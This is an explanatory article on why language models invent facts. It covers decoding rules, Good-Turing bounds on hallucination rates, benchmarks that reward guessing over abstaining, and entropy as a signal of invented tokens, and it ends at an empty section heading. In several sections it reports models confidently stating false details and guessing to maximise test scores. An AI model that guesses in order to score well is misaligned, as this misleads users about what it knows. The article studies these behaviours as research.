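# Invented facts at uncertain decoding steps in language models, and whether search-based decoding makes them more common

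## How a language model chooses words, and what counts as an invented fact

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use language models to build each answer from these probabilities, one small piece at a time. The answers are fluent on almost any subject, but they can contain invented facts, which researchers usually call hallucinations. An invented fact is a detail, such as a birth year, a court case or a book title, that is stated confidently but is false or has no basis. These errors come partly from the probabilities themselves and may also come from decoding, the rule that turns the probabilities into text. Published surveys contradict one another about which decoding rules make the problem worse.

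### Probabilities for the next token

A language model builds text from tokens, each a word or part of a word, and its vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. At each position the model computes a score for every token, and the softmax formula converts the scores into positive probabilities that sum to 1. A decoding rule then picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. Aboulalaâ (2026), in the mathematical exposition *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, stresses that the model's output at each step is the full set of probabilities and that choosing a token from it is a separate decision. An engineer can therefore change the decoding rule without changing the model.

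The probability of a whole text follows from the steps by the chain rule. Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, and the probabilities multiply:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

A text of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. Programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying, which is equivalent. Each extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1, so extending a text always lowers its probability. This causes problems for any method that searches for the most probable text.

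Entropy expresses how widely the probability spreads at a single step:

$$H=-\sum_{v}p(v)\,\ln p(v)$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. Suppose that after "The capital of France is" a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.97 and three other tokens 0.01 each. The entropy is about 0.17. Now suppose that after "The architect was born in" it gives ten different years 0.1 each. The entropy is 2.30. Raising $e$ to the entropy gives a more intuitive figure, the number of equally likely options that would be just as uncertain: about 1.2 for the capital and 10 for the birth year. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, work through a case in between. A model completes "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates" with "raise" at 0.6, "cut" at 0.3 and "hold" at 0.1, for an entropy of about 0.90.

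A high-entropy step is a point in the text where many next tokens have appreciable probability, as with the ten birth years. High entropy does not always mean that the model lacks knowledge. After "The story begins with", an example from Aboulalaâ, the probability spreads widely because many continuations are good. It spreads in the same way over the architect's birth year, although only one year is right.

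### Rules for picking a token

Greedy decoding chooses the most likely token at each step, without accounting for how that choice affects the rest of the text. For the Bank of Canada sentence, it always chooses "raise".

Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so "raise" appears about six times in ten. Tens of thousands of unlikely tokens each keep a tiny probability, and together they may make up, say, 3% of the total. Aboulalaâ calculates that, with unadjusted probabilities, sampling 500 tokens will almost certainly pick at least one of these unlikely tokens. Everything after it then builds on that token. Engineers therefore adjust the probabilities before the draw.

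Temperature is the most common way to do this. The program divides every score by a number $T$ before applying the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. The 60% probability of "raise" becomes 78% at $T=0.5$ and 47% at $T=2$. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities and draws from those. But $k$ stays fixed while the spread of probabilities changes from step to step. A $k$ of 40 is far too large after "The capital of France is" and may be too small at the start of a story.

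Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities sum to at least $p$, and draws from that set. The set grows as the probabilities become more spread out. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* to cut off the unreliable tail of the distribution. With $p=0.9$, it keeps only "Paris" in the first example above and nine of the ten birth years in the second. So top-p removes absurd candidates but leaves nine plausible years, at most one of them correct. Temperature has no effect in the second example, since ten equal probabilities stay equal at any setting.

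Beam search keeps several partial texts at once. At each step it extends each one by every possible token, scores the results by total probability, and keeps the $k$ most probable ($k$ is the beam width, unrelated to the $k$ of top-k). It stops when the most probable text it has kept is complete. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and token B has 0.4, but the most probable token after A has probability 0.3 and the most probable token after B has 0.9. Greedy decoding takes A and ends with a two-token text of probability 0.18. Beam search with a width of two finds the text that starts with B, which has probability 0.36.

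Even so, beam search only approximates the most probable text. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible texts of up to twenty tokens than atoms in the observable universe. No program can list them all. Many implementations also correct the score for length, because raw probability favours short texts.

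People often confuse two properties of these rules, determinism and search. A rule is deterministic if the same model and prompt give the same output every time. A rule is search-based if it compares whole candidate sequences before choosing one. Greedy decoding is deterministic but involves no search, since it has only one candidate. Beam search is both deterministic and search-based, while ordinary sampling is neither, even at a low temperature. Sampling several complete answers and then picking one of them combines search with randomness. "Search" here means comparing candidate texts, not looking things up on the web.

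Researchers studying invented facts have examined beam search more than any other decoding rule, but chat models now generally use sampling. According to Aboulalaâ, beam search had disappeared from conversational systems by 2026, and sampling with temperature and top-p was the norm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all set the default temperature in their APIs to 1.0, and several of the newest models reject any other setting. Evidence about beam search therefore applies to current chat models only by inference.

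### True to the world and true to a source

An invented fact is a specific claim, such as a name, date or number, that a model outputs as fact although it is false or baseless. Checking for one means testing the output's factuality, which is its agreement with the world. Many experiments instead test faithfulness, which is whether the output agrees with a text or set of data that the model received as input.

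Whether a statement is true and whether its source supports it are separate questions. In *Neural Path Hunter*, Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) trained a dialogue system on conversations paired with entries from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as who wrote which book. In one conversation about Roald Dahl, the system replied that Dahl also wrote *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*. H. G. Wells wrote both, so the reply was false, and the supplied entries did not support it. If the system had named *Matilda* instead, the reply would have been true, but a grader following the instructions would still have marked it as a hallucination if the supplied entries left *Matilda* out. A summary can also be faithful to a news article and still be false, because it repeats the article's mistake.

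This problem with the grading arises in practice. In the dataset that Dziri and colleagues used, 54.8% of the replies mention people, titles or places that neither the conversation nor the nearby part of the graph supports. Some of those mentions are presumably true. A system trained on such replies also learns to add unsupported details, whatever decoding rule it uses later.

Faithfulness is easier to grade than factuality because the grader has the source. It is also the natural standard for translation and summarisation, the tasks engineers mainly used beam search for. Much of the evidence on beam search therefore concerns faithfulness, and it applies to factuality only to the extent that unsupported details are also false.

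The word "hallucination" often covers both, and sometimes more. Pesaranghader and Li even count repetitive, degenerate text as hallucination, though such text can be useless without containing a false claim. Under a definition that wide, almost any fault in a decoding rule counts as evidence that the rule causes hallucination.

### Two opposite diagnoses

In *Hallucinations in LLMs* (August 2026), a survey of causes and remedies, Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur attribute hallucinations partly to decoding rules that favour probable tokens, naming greedy decoding, beam search and low-temperature sampling. They argue that such rules entrench likely errors. For example, when a model generates a biography, "doctor" may be the most likely occupation for someone who was in fact a lawyer. If the rule selects "doctor", later tokens depend on it, and the model produces a consistent but false life story. They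 grant that beam search can reduce some instability, but say it does not help if the high-probability sequences are wrong.

Pesaranghader and Li, writing in January 2026, emphasize randomness. They say that top-p sampling and high temperatures raise the risk of nonsensical or unfactual text, and they recommend tighter settings where accuracy matters. As an illustration rather than an experiment, they use the capital of France, where a low temperature gives "Paris" and a high one adds a speculative remark about Lyon.

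Both mechanisms are plausible, and both could be at work. Determining which one dominates requires looking at the evidence each side cites.

Lamba and colleagues cite two papers for the general claim that probable-token rules increase hallucination. In one of them, Stahlberg and Byrne studied translation from English to German. They devised an exact search that always finds the model's most probable translation, and compared it with greedy decoding and with beam search at a width of ten. On a standard scale of overlap with human translations, greedy decoding scored 29.3, beam search 30.3 and exact search 2.1. Exact search scored so low because the model's most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. The most probable translation can therefore be much worse than a less probable one. But the result provides very little evidence about invention, since an empty translation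 contains no invented facts and Stahlberg and Byrne did not count invented content.

Pesaranghader and Li cite the other paper, by Holtzman and colleagues, for the opposite claim. Holtzman and colleagues generated 5,000 passages by having GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, continue the openings of web pages under different decoding rules. With greedy decoding, 73.7% of passages ended in a repetitive loop, compared with 28.9% with beam search and 0.3% of human text. Pure sampling avoided the loops but often produced incoherent text. The researchers also measured how predictable and varied the passages were, and asked human raters how typical the text seemed. They did not check whether any statement was true, and could hardly have done so for their best-known example, which continues a made-up news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes.

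So the paper supports neither side on invented facts. It is especially poor evidence against top-p, because Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p to fix the incoherence of pure sampling, and it did best in their human evaluation.

The dialogue study by Dziri and colleagues provides better evidence for blaming randomness. They collected 300 replies under each of five decoding rules and had three people grade every reply against the supplied facts. Adding up their categories of hallucination gives the following shares.

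| Decoding rule | Replies with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 21.3% |
| Beam search | 25.7% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 31.7% |
| Top-p, p = 0.5 | 33.0% |
| Top-k, k = 20 | 40.3% |

Greedy decoding, one of the rules that Lamba and colleagues blame, did best. With 300 replies per rule, chance could easily account for the four-point gap between greedy decoding and beam search, but not for the nineteen-point gap between greedy decoding and top-k. But top-p at 0.5 did slightly worse than top-p at 0.9, although it allows less randomness and so should have done better.

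It is less clear how far the result extends, because the study tested GPT-2, measured faithfulness, and gave the model the relevant facts in its input. Dziri and colleagues suggest that a model given the facts often assigns the correct reply the highest probability. If so, choosing a less likely token tends to make the reply false. The architect's birth year is not in the input, and there is little reason to think that the most likely of ten years with nearly equal probabilities is correct. The small gap between greedy decoding and beam search also doesn't show how search affects invention in general, since search has reduced it in some tasks and increased it in others.

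## Why a model supplies a detail it does not know

When a language model lacks a fact, such as the architect's birth year, it spreads probability over several candidates because of how it was trained. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which continues any text it receives. Later stages, together called post-training, turn the base model into a chat assistant and largely determine whether it writes one of the candidates or says that it does not know.

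### Facts that follow no pattern

At each position in the training text, the model incurs a penalty of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Pretraining adjusts the model to minimise the average penalty. Suppose a sentence gives the birthday of someone about whom the model has no information, and treat each of the 365 dates as one token. If the model gives every date a probability of 1/365, the average penalty is ln 365, or 5.90. If it gives one date 0.9 and splits the remaining 0.1 among the others, the penalty is tiny when that date is right, but this happens only once in 365 times, so the average penalty rises to 8.18. Pretraining therefore favours the even distribution.

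OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares this to labelling photographs of pets. With enough examples, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of examples will let it work out a pet's birthday from a photograph. Spelling is like telling cats from dogs because it follows rules. Country capitals follow no rule but recur so often in the training text that a model can memorise them. Models have trouble with facts that are both arbitrary and rare.

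After "She was born on", almost every continuation in the training text is a date, because people who write those words usually know the date. A model that is uncertain of the date could in principle avoid a false statement by favouring words that leave it out, but Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that a continuation such as "actually never mind, I have no idea" is unlikely when the training text contains no such retractions. The dates therefore share nearly all the probability, even though no single date has much of it. Any decoding rule will then almost certainly pick a date, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong.

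In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open-weight model at the time, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. They told it to give the date only if it knew it. On three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. Sampling from a spread-out distribution would be expected to give different answers like these, although the paper does not report the underlying probabilities. The researchers also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year, and two named the wrong university.

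### The bound from facts seen once

Kalai and Vempala turned this intuition into a lower bound on how often a base model must invent facts. The bound covers arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from the rest of the training text, such as what a particular person ate last Tuesday and where. The simplest version assumes that the model writes without a prompt, that the training documents are independent draws from one source, that each document contains at most one such fact, and that all the facts are true. A further assumption, called "regularity", is that all statements missing from the training text are, on average, equally likely to be true.

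The argument starts with an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If a training set contains a million statements of fact and 200,000 of them occur exactly once, then about 20% of future statements from the same source should be new. This is because if one statement is removed at random and the rest are treated as the training set, the removed statement is new exactly when it occurred only once, which happens 20% of the time.

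Now suppose the model is calibrated. Kalai and Vempala mean by this that facts the model generates with a given probability turn up about that often, on average, in real text. Such a model has to reserve about 20% of its output for statements it never saw in training. It has no way to tell the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true. Nearly all of that 20% therefore goes to inventions. With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training set,

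$$\text{hallucination rate}\ \ge\ \widehat{MF}-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\widehat{MF}$ is the share of facts seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of training documents. The last two terms are small when false statements far outnumber true ones and the training set is large. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about people's lunches occur only once, in which case a calibrated model would invent about half of its statements about lunches.

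Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that receive questions and may answer "I don't know". In their version each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others, and one way of writing it. The bound becomes

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ \text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta$$

Here sr is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples $N$. $|E_c|$ is the number of possible wrong answers to question $c$ (364 for birthdays), and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. With sr at 20% and a billion training examples, the second term is 0.0055 and the third is 0.0050, so a perfectly calibrated model must err at least 18.9% of the time. With a million examples, that minimum falls to 7.7%. The paper also proves that some calibrated model gets close to the minimum, with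 an error rate of at most about 20% in this example.

The same paper derives its bounds by relating a model's error rate when writing to its error rate when classifying statements as true or false. Suppose a test contains half true statements and half random errors, and the model classifies a statement as true when it assigns it a probability above a certain threshold. Apart from small corrections and the miscalibration term, the model's error rate when writing is at least twice its error rate on this test. A model that cannot distinguish real birthdays from false ones will misclassify nearly half of them, so nearly all the birthdays it writes will be wrong. Misspellings are easy to detect, so the bound allows a model to spell almost perfectly.

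### How far the bound reaches

Kalai and Vempala think hallucination is avoidable, despite the title of their 2023 paper. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never invents anything. The bound does not apply to it because it is badly calibrated as a model of text, since ordinary text contains many facts outside the database. But adding many "I don't know" answers to the training data does not remove the bound, because the 2025 version already accounts for them.

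The calibration assumption is reasonable for base models. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on a group of statements that make up only 60% of the training text. Scaling those probabilities down would reduce the average penalty, so pretraining tends to correct the mismatch. Post-training optimizes for other objectives and can undo this calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and much less so afterward.

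That makes the bound much weaker for chat models, but it does not make them accurate. A model that gives every unknown person's birthday as 1 January, with complete certainty, is badly calibrated and still wrong 364 times in 365. Miscalibration reduces hallucination only if it moves probability away from guesses and towards abstentions or facts the model has learned well. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, deliberately concentrated probability on well-learned facts, and hallucination fell.

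In both bounds, the error rate is the total probability that the model assigns to false statements, which is how often plain sampling at a temperature of 1 produces them. Greedy decoding, top-p and beam search effectively replace the model's distribution with another one, which need not be calibrated. The bounds therefore do not show whether search makes invention more or less common.

It also fails to explain why models have often invented references, one of the best-known kinds of invented fact. Authors and publishers repeat the titles of books and articles on web pages, CVs and reference lists, so few titles should occur only once in the training text. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one cause, since a model's parameters have to store many kinds of information besides titles. Errors in the training text are another possible cause, which the bound does not cover because it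 rests on the assumption that every training statement is true.

### Tests that reward guessing

Since a chat model can abstain, Kalai and colleagues need a different explanation for why so many still guess. In the second half of their 2025 paper they blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts $L$ points for a wrong one, with 0 for "I don't know". An answer that has probability $p$ of being right earns on average

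$$p-(1-p)L$$

which is above zero only when $p$ exceeds $L/(1+L)$. With a penalty of 1 it pays to answer when $p$ is above 50%, and with a penalty of 3 when it is above 75%. With no penalty it always pays to answer. Even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday beats an abstention.

Most prominent tests have no penalty for wrong answers. The researchers examined ten, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses another language model to grade replies on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an abstention could score 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

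Kalai, Nachum and colleagues illustrate this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026) with the results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

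The researchers then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its share of correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9. About one in ten of the extra answers was right, which suggests that the model had mostly been abstaining on questions it could not answer.

The mathematics describes only what a test-taker should do to maximise its score. It does not show that tests cause models to guess, which would also require developers to let test scores guide their choice of data, training methods and models. Developers probably do this to some extent, but neither paper measures how much of the guessing comes from it. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, because it abstains often and OpenAI released it while most popular tests still gave no credit for abstaining.

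The *Nature* paper does show that the incentive exists for current methods of reducing hallucination. The researchers had each of four leading models abstain whenever two of its own answers disagreed. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%, but its correct answers also fell, from 49% to 42%. All four models lost accuracy, so a developer who cared mainly about accuracy would reject the method.

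Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. When they did this with a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score under that penalty rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered. So stating the penalty helps, but the models still answer too often when the penalty is high. To abstain at the right times, a model also needs some internal signal of whether it has the answer.

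### Familiar names and the default refusal

Researchers have found a signal of this kind, although it tracks familiarity with a name more closely than knowledge of the particular fact. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into directions, some of which match recognisable concepts. They found directions that indicate whether the model recognises the person or thing in a question. By changing the activity along these directions, they could make a chat model refuse questions about things it knew, or invent attributes for unknown things it would otherwise have refused to discuss. They had found the directions in the base model, so post-training seems to have put an existing mechanism to a new use.

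In 2025 researchers at Anthropic described a more detailed mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They tested it with Michael Batkin, a name the model does not recognise. When asked in the chat format which sport he plays, it generated an apology and a statement that it could not find a record of him. Without the chat format, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball".

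The researchers traced the apology to a group of internal features (patterns of activity) that promote a "can't answer" response. The chat format itself activates these features, so refusal is the default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other "known answer" features that suppress the refusal, and the model answers "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened those features for Jordan, it sometimes gave answers such as "Underspecified".

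This mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it said it could not name any. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse. Karpathy's name probably switched off the refusal, leaving the model to produce the most plausible title it could.

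If this holds more widely, moderately well-known subjects may be riskier than completely obscure ones. OpenAI makes a similar point about language, with the example that a model that knows some Māori has to judge whether it knows enough for the question, while one that knows none can answer that it doesn't know any.

The Anthropic evidence comes from a few selected examples in a single model, and some experiments did not go as expected. For instance, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Many other interventions worked only with unusually strong changes, which suggests that the researchers had found only part of the mechanism.

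### How often current models invent answers

The *Nature* paper also reports results for four leading models its researchers tested in February 2026. The table shows those for the original SimpleQA questions, with no instruction about guessing. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's average scores with and without a penalty.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
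| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave nearly the same share of wrong answers, for different reasons. Gemini had learned far more of the answers than Claude but almost never abstained, whereas Claude declined to answer a third of the questions.

Newer models do considerably better on a different test. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of difficult factual questions, scored with a penalty for wrong answers but none for abstentions. A score of 0 means as many wrong answers as correct ones. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company behind the test, reported at its release in November 2025 that even the best models scored just above 0. By the start of November 2026, the top score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was 54,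 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company had removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the comparison probably understates the improvement.

The company also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%. Together with its score of 54, this implies that it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and gives partial answers or none to the rest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its score of 46 implies that it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 69%, roughly six times that of Gemini 4 Carbon.

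Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. A low rate does not by itself make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. These figures also do not estimate how often the models invent facts in ordinary conversation, where many questions are easier.

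## How well uncertainty at a step predicts an invented fact

A program that runs a language model already has the probability of every possible next token, so it can compute the entropy at each step with almost no extra computation. Entropy can rise when the model lacks a fact, so the program could use it to flag an invented birth year while the model is still writing the sentence. This check would make mistakes, because entropy also rises for harmless reasons and a model can write a false detail when its entropy is low.

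### Why probability spreads over many tokens

The architect's ten equally likely birth years have an entropy of 2.30, the same as ten equally likely answers to "Name an animal that lives in the desert", although at most one of the years is right and all ten animals could be correct answers.

Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, express this difference by splitting the entropy into two sums. If $V_h$ is the set of tokens that would be false in the given context, then

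$$H=-\sum_{v\notin V_h}p(v)\ln p(v)\;-\sum_{v\in V_h}p(v)\ln p(v)$$

Suppose a model gives ten birth years equal probability and only one is right. The entropy is 2.30 nats, of which the right year contributes 0.23 and the nine wrong years contribute 2.07, and sampling produces a false year nine times in ten. If the model is instead choosing among ten equally likely desert animals, all of them correct answers, the entropy is still 2.30, but false answers contribute none of it and sampling never produces one. A program can compute only the total entropy, because splitting it into these two parts requires knowing which tokens are false.

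The formula also shows that low entropy does not guarantee a true answer. A wrong year with a probability of 0.99 adds only 0.01 to the entropy.

Probability can also spread because one answer has several wordings. In an example from *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026), the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model assigns a probability of 0.244 to "Saint", 0.115 to "St" and 0.131 to "C", which begins another accepted name. These total 0.49, but the most likely single token is "Mos", at 0.312, which begins a wrong answer. Entropy counts the three correct openings as if they began different answers. Semantic entropy, which groups complete answers by meaning, avoids this problem but requires generating several answers to each question.

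*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measures how much less well uncertainty predicts wrong answers when a question has several right ones. It tests five models and 16 measures of uncertainty on 539 questions, each in three versions. The first version has a single right answer. The second accepts any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out so much context that the only sensible reply is to ask what the question means. Each measure is scored on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of right answers above wrong ones. The average entropy over the tokens of an answer scored 0.593 on questions with one right answer and 0.405 on questions with several.

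This drop is expected mathematically. If $N$ answers are equally good and a model knows them all, each gets a probability of $1/N$ and the entropy is $\ln N$. Entropy therefore rises with the number of right answers the model knows, but a measure based on it treats high entropy as a sign of ignorance. The drop was an average, though, and for two of the five models some of the 16 measures did slightly better when several answers were right.

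Ambiguous questions caused the opposite problem. The models almost never asked for clarification and instead answered one interpretation, with less measured uncertainty than they had on questions they got wrong. Entropy at a step measures uncertainty about the next token, which can be low even when the question is unclear. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that uncertainty predicts errors better when combined with a separate signal of how ambiguous the question is.

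### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in a model's knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the data. The opening of a story has aleatoric uncertainty, because even a perfect model could not predict which of many good openings comes next. A single set of probabilities does not separate the two kinds, so Xiao and Wang used an ensemble, a group of models trained separately for the same task.

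Let $H_m$ be the entropy of model $m$ at a given step, and let $\bar p$ be the average of the probabilities from all $M$ models. Then

$$u_{\text{aleatoric}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H_m,\qquad u_{\text{epistemic}}=H(\bar p)-u_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

Aleatoric uncertainty is thus the average spread within each model, and epistemic uncertainty is whatever the models' disagreement adds.

Xiao and Wang illustrate this with three models and three possible tokens. Suppose each model gives every token a probability of one third. Each model has an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10, and so does their average. The aleatoric uncertainty is therefore 1.10 and the epistemic uncertainty is zero. Now suppose each model gives 0.98 to a different token and 0.01 to each of the other two. The average is again one third for each token, with an entropy of 1.10, but each model's entropy is 0.11. The epistemic uncertainty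 is therefore 0.99.

The formula counts a missing fact as epistemic uncertainty only to the extent that the predictions of the models in an ensemble differ. If all the models learned to spread their probability evenly over the possible dates of an unknown birthday, as pretraining encourages, they would agree perfectly, and the formula would count all the entropy as aleatoric.

### Captions, table descriptions and news summaries

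Xiao and Wang tested the link between entropy and hallucination on four systems that write captions for photographs. For each system they judged by hand whether the verbs in 400 captions suited the picture. The table shows each system's percentage of unsuitable verbs, grouped by the entropy at the step where it chose the verb.

| Entropy at the verb | FC | Att2In | BUTD | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
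| Up to 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 0.8 to 1.6 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| 1.6 to 2.4 | 2% | 3% | 2% | 7% |
| 2.4 to 3.2 | 13% | 7% | 13% | 9% |
| 3.2 to 4.0 | 16% | 12% | 17% | 12% |
| Above 4.0 | 31% | 22% | 26% | 44% |

Unsuitable verbs were rare at low entropy and became much more common as it rose. Yet most verbs were suitable even above 4.0, where the system was at least as uncertain as if it were choosing among 55 equally likely tokens. Two captions by the BUTD system, which the researchers picked as illustrations, show that entropy is a poor guide to a single case. The system correctly wrote "motorcycle" at an entropy of 4.80 for a picture of a motorcycle covered in vines, but incorrectly wrote "cake" at 5.29 for a picture with candles that looked like cakes.

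The correlations for single tokens were accordingly weak. Hallucination's correlation with epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.27 to 0.36, and its correlation with aleatoric uncertainty from 0.13 to 0.30. Even a correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation. Epistemic uncertainty was the better predictor in all four systems, as the theory suggests, though in one the difference was only 0.014.

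The link looks much stronger in Xiao and Wang's other experiment, where a system wrote sentences describing Wikipedia tables. They averaged the entropy over each sentence and compared the 5% of sentences with the lowest averages, the middle 5% and the highest 5%. Graders found 99.0% of the low-entropy sentences faithful to the table, 78.9% of the middle group and 41.3% of the high-entropy group.

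Part of that contrast comes from comparing the extremes. Only 46.0% of the high-entropy sentences were fluent, against 100% of the low-entropy ones. High average entropy therefore identified sentences that were bad in general, and unsupported details were one of several faults in them.

In *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022) measured models' uncertainty at the point where a hallucination begins in a news summary. They used 500 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries in which annotators had marked everything the article did not support. In one summarisation model, the average entropy was 4.20 at the first token of an unsupported passage and 3.69 at supported tokens. In BART, a stronger model, it was 3.12 and 2.39. If the logarithms are natural, BART's uncertainty was equivalent to an even choice among about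 23 tokens at the start of an unsupported passage and 11 at supported tokens.

These differences are far larger than chance would produce, but they were measured on summaries written by people. Van der Poel and colleagues ran the finished summaries through the models, recorded the entropy at each token, and found that the models were less certain where the human writer had added something from outside the article. The same probably holds when a model adds such a detail itself, but this measurement does not test it.

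### The start of an invented detail

More recent studies use text that chat models wrote. Many report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen invented item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the score does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly.

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, examined responses by four open-weight chat models given a source text or data. Annotators had marked the unsupported passages, which were typically six to eight tokens long. Entropy distinguished the first token of such a passage from supported tokens with an AUROC close to 0.8, but for later tokens the AUROC was only slightly above 0.5.

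The likely reason is that a model makes only one real choice when it invents a fact. After it has written the first word of a made-up book title, it often has little uncertainty about the rest, because each token depends on those before it. Averaging entropy over a whole passage therefore dilutes the one informative value with many uninformative ones. Even at the first token, the signal was unreliable within individual responses, where Snel and Oh found that its strength varied widely.

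The figure of 0.8 probably also overstates how well entropy predicts an invented fact. Snel and Oh compared first hallucinated tokens with all supported tokens, which include words like "of" and the second halves of names. A name or number tends to begin at a high-entropy step whether or not it is true, so the figure may partly reflect how well entropy predicts where a new detail begins.

Yeom and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing right and wrong answers at the same point. They asked Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight chat model, trivia questions and told it to answer in a complete sentence. In each of 500 answers, they located the commitment step, where the model writes the token that determines its answer. In "The capital of France is Paris", that step produces "Paris".

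Entropy peaked at the commitment step in both right and wrong answers. It was higher on average in wrong answers, but the two distributions overlapped substantially, and the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). The probability of the token the model wrote distinguished wrong answers from right ones no better, with an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.62 at and around that step.

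Entropy was also a poor guide to the location of the commitment step. The highest-entropy step was the commitment step in only 20% of the answers, and was within one token of it in 32%. A sentence can have several points of high uncertainty. In one of Yeom and colleagues' examples, entropy rises first at a word that places the answer in Britain and again at "Nicola", where the answer itself begins. The earlier word narrows the subject but doesn't state the fact the question asks for.

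The paper is inconsistent about another property of these 500 answers. For the wrong answers, the right answer had an average probability of 0.77 at the commitment step according to the main text, but near zero according to an appendix. The entropy measurements do not depend on this figure, but the contradiction is a reason to want them replicated, particularly since they come from a single model.

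### Entropy compared with probes

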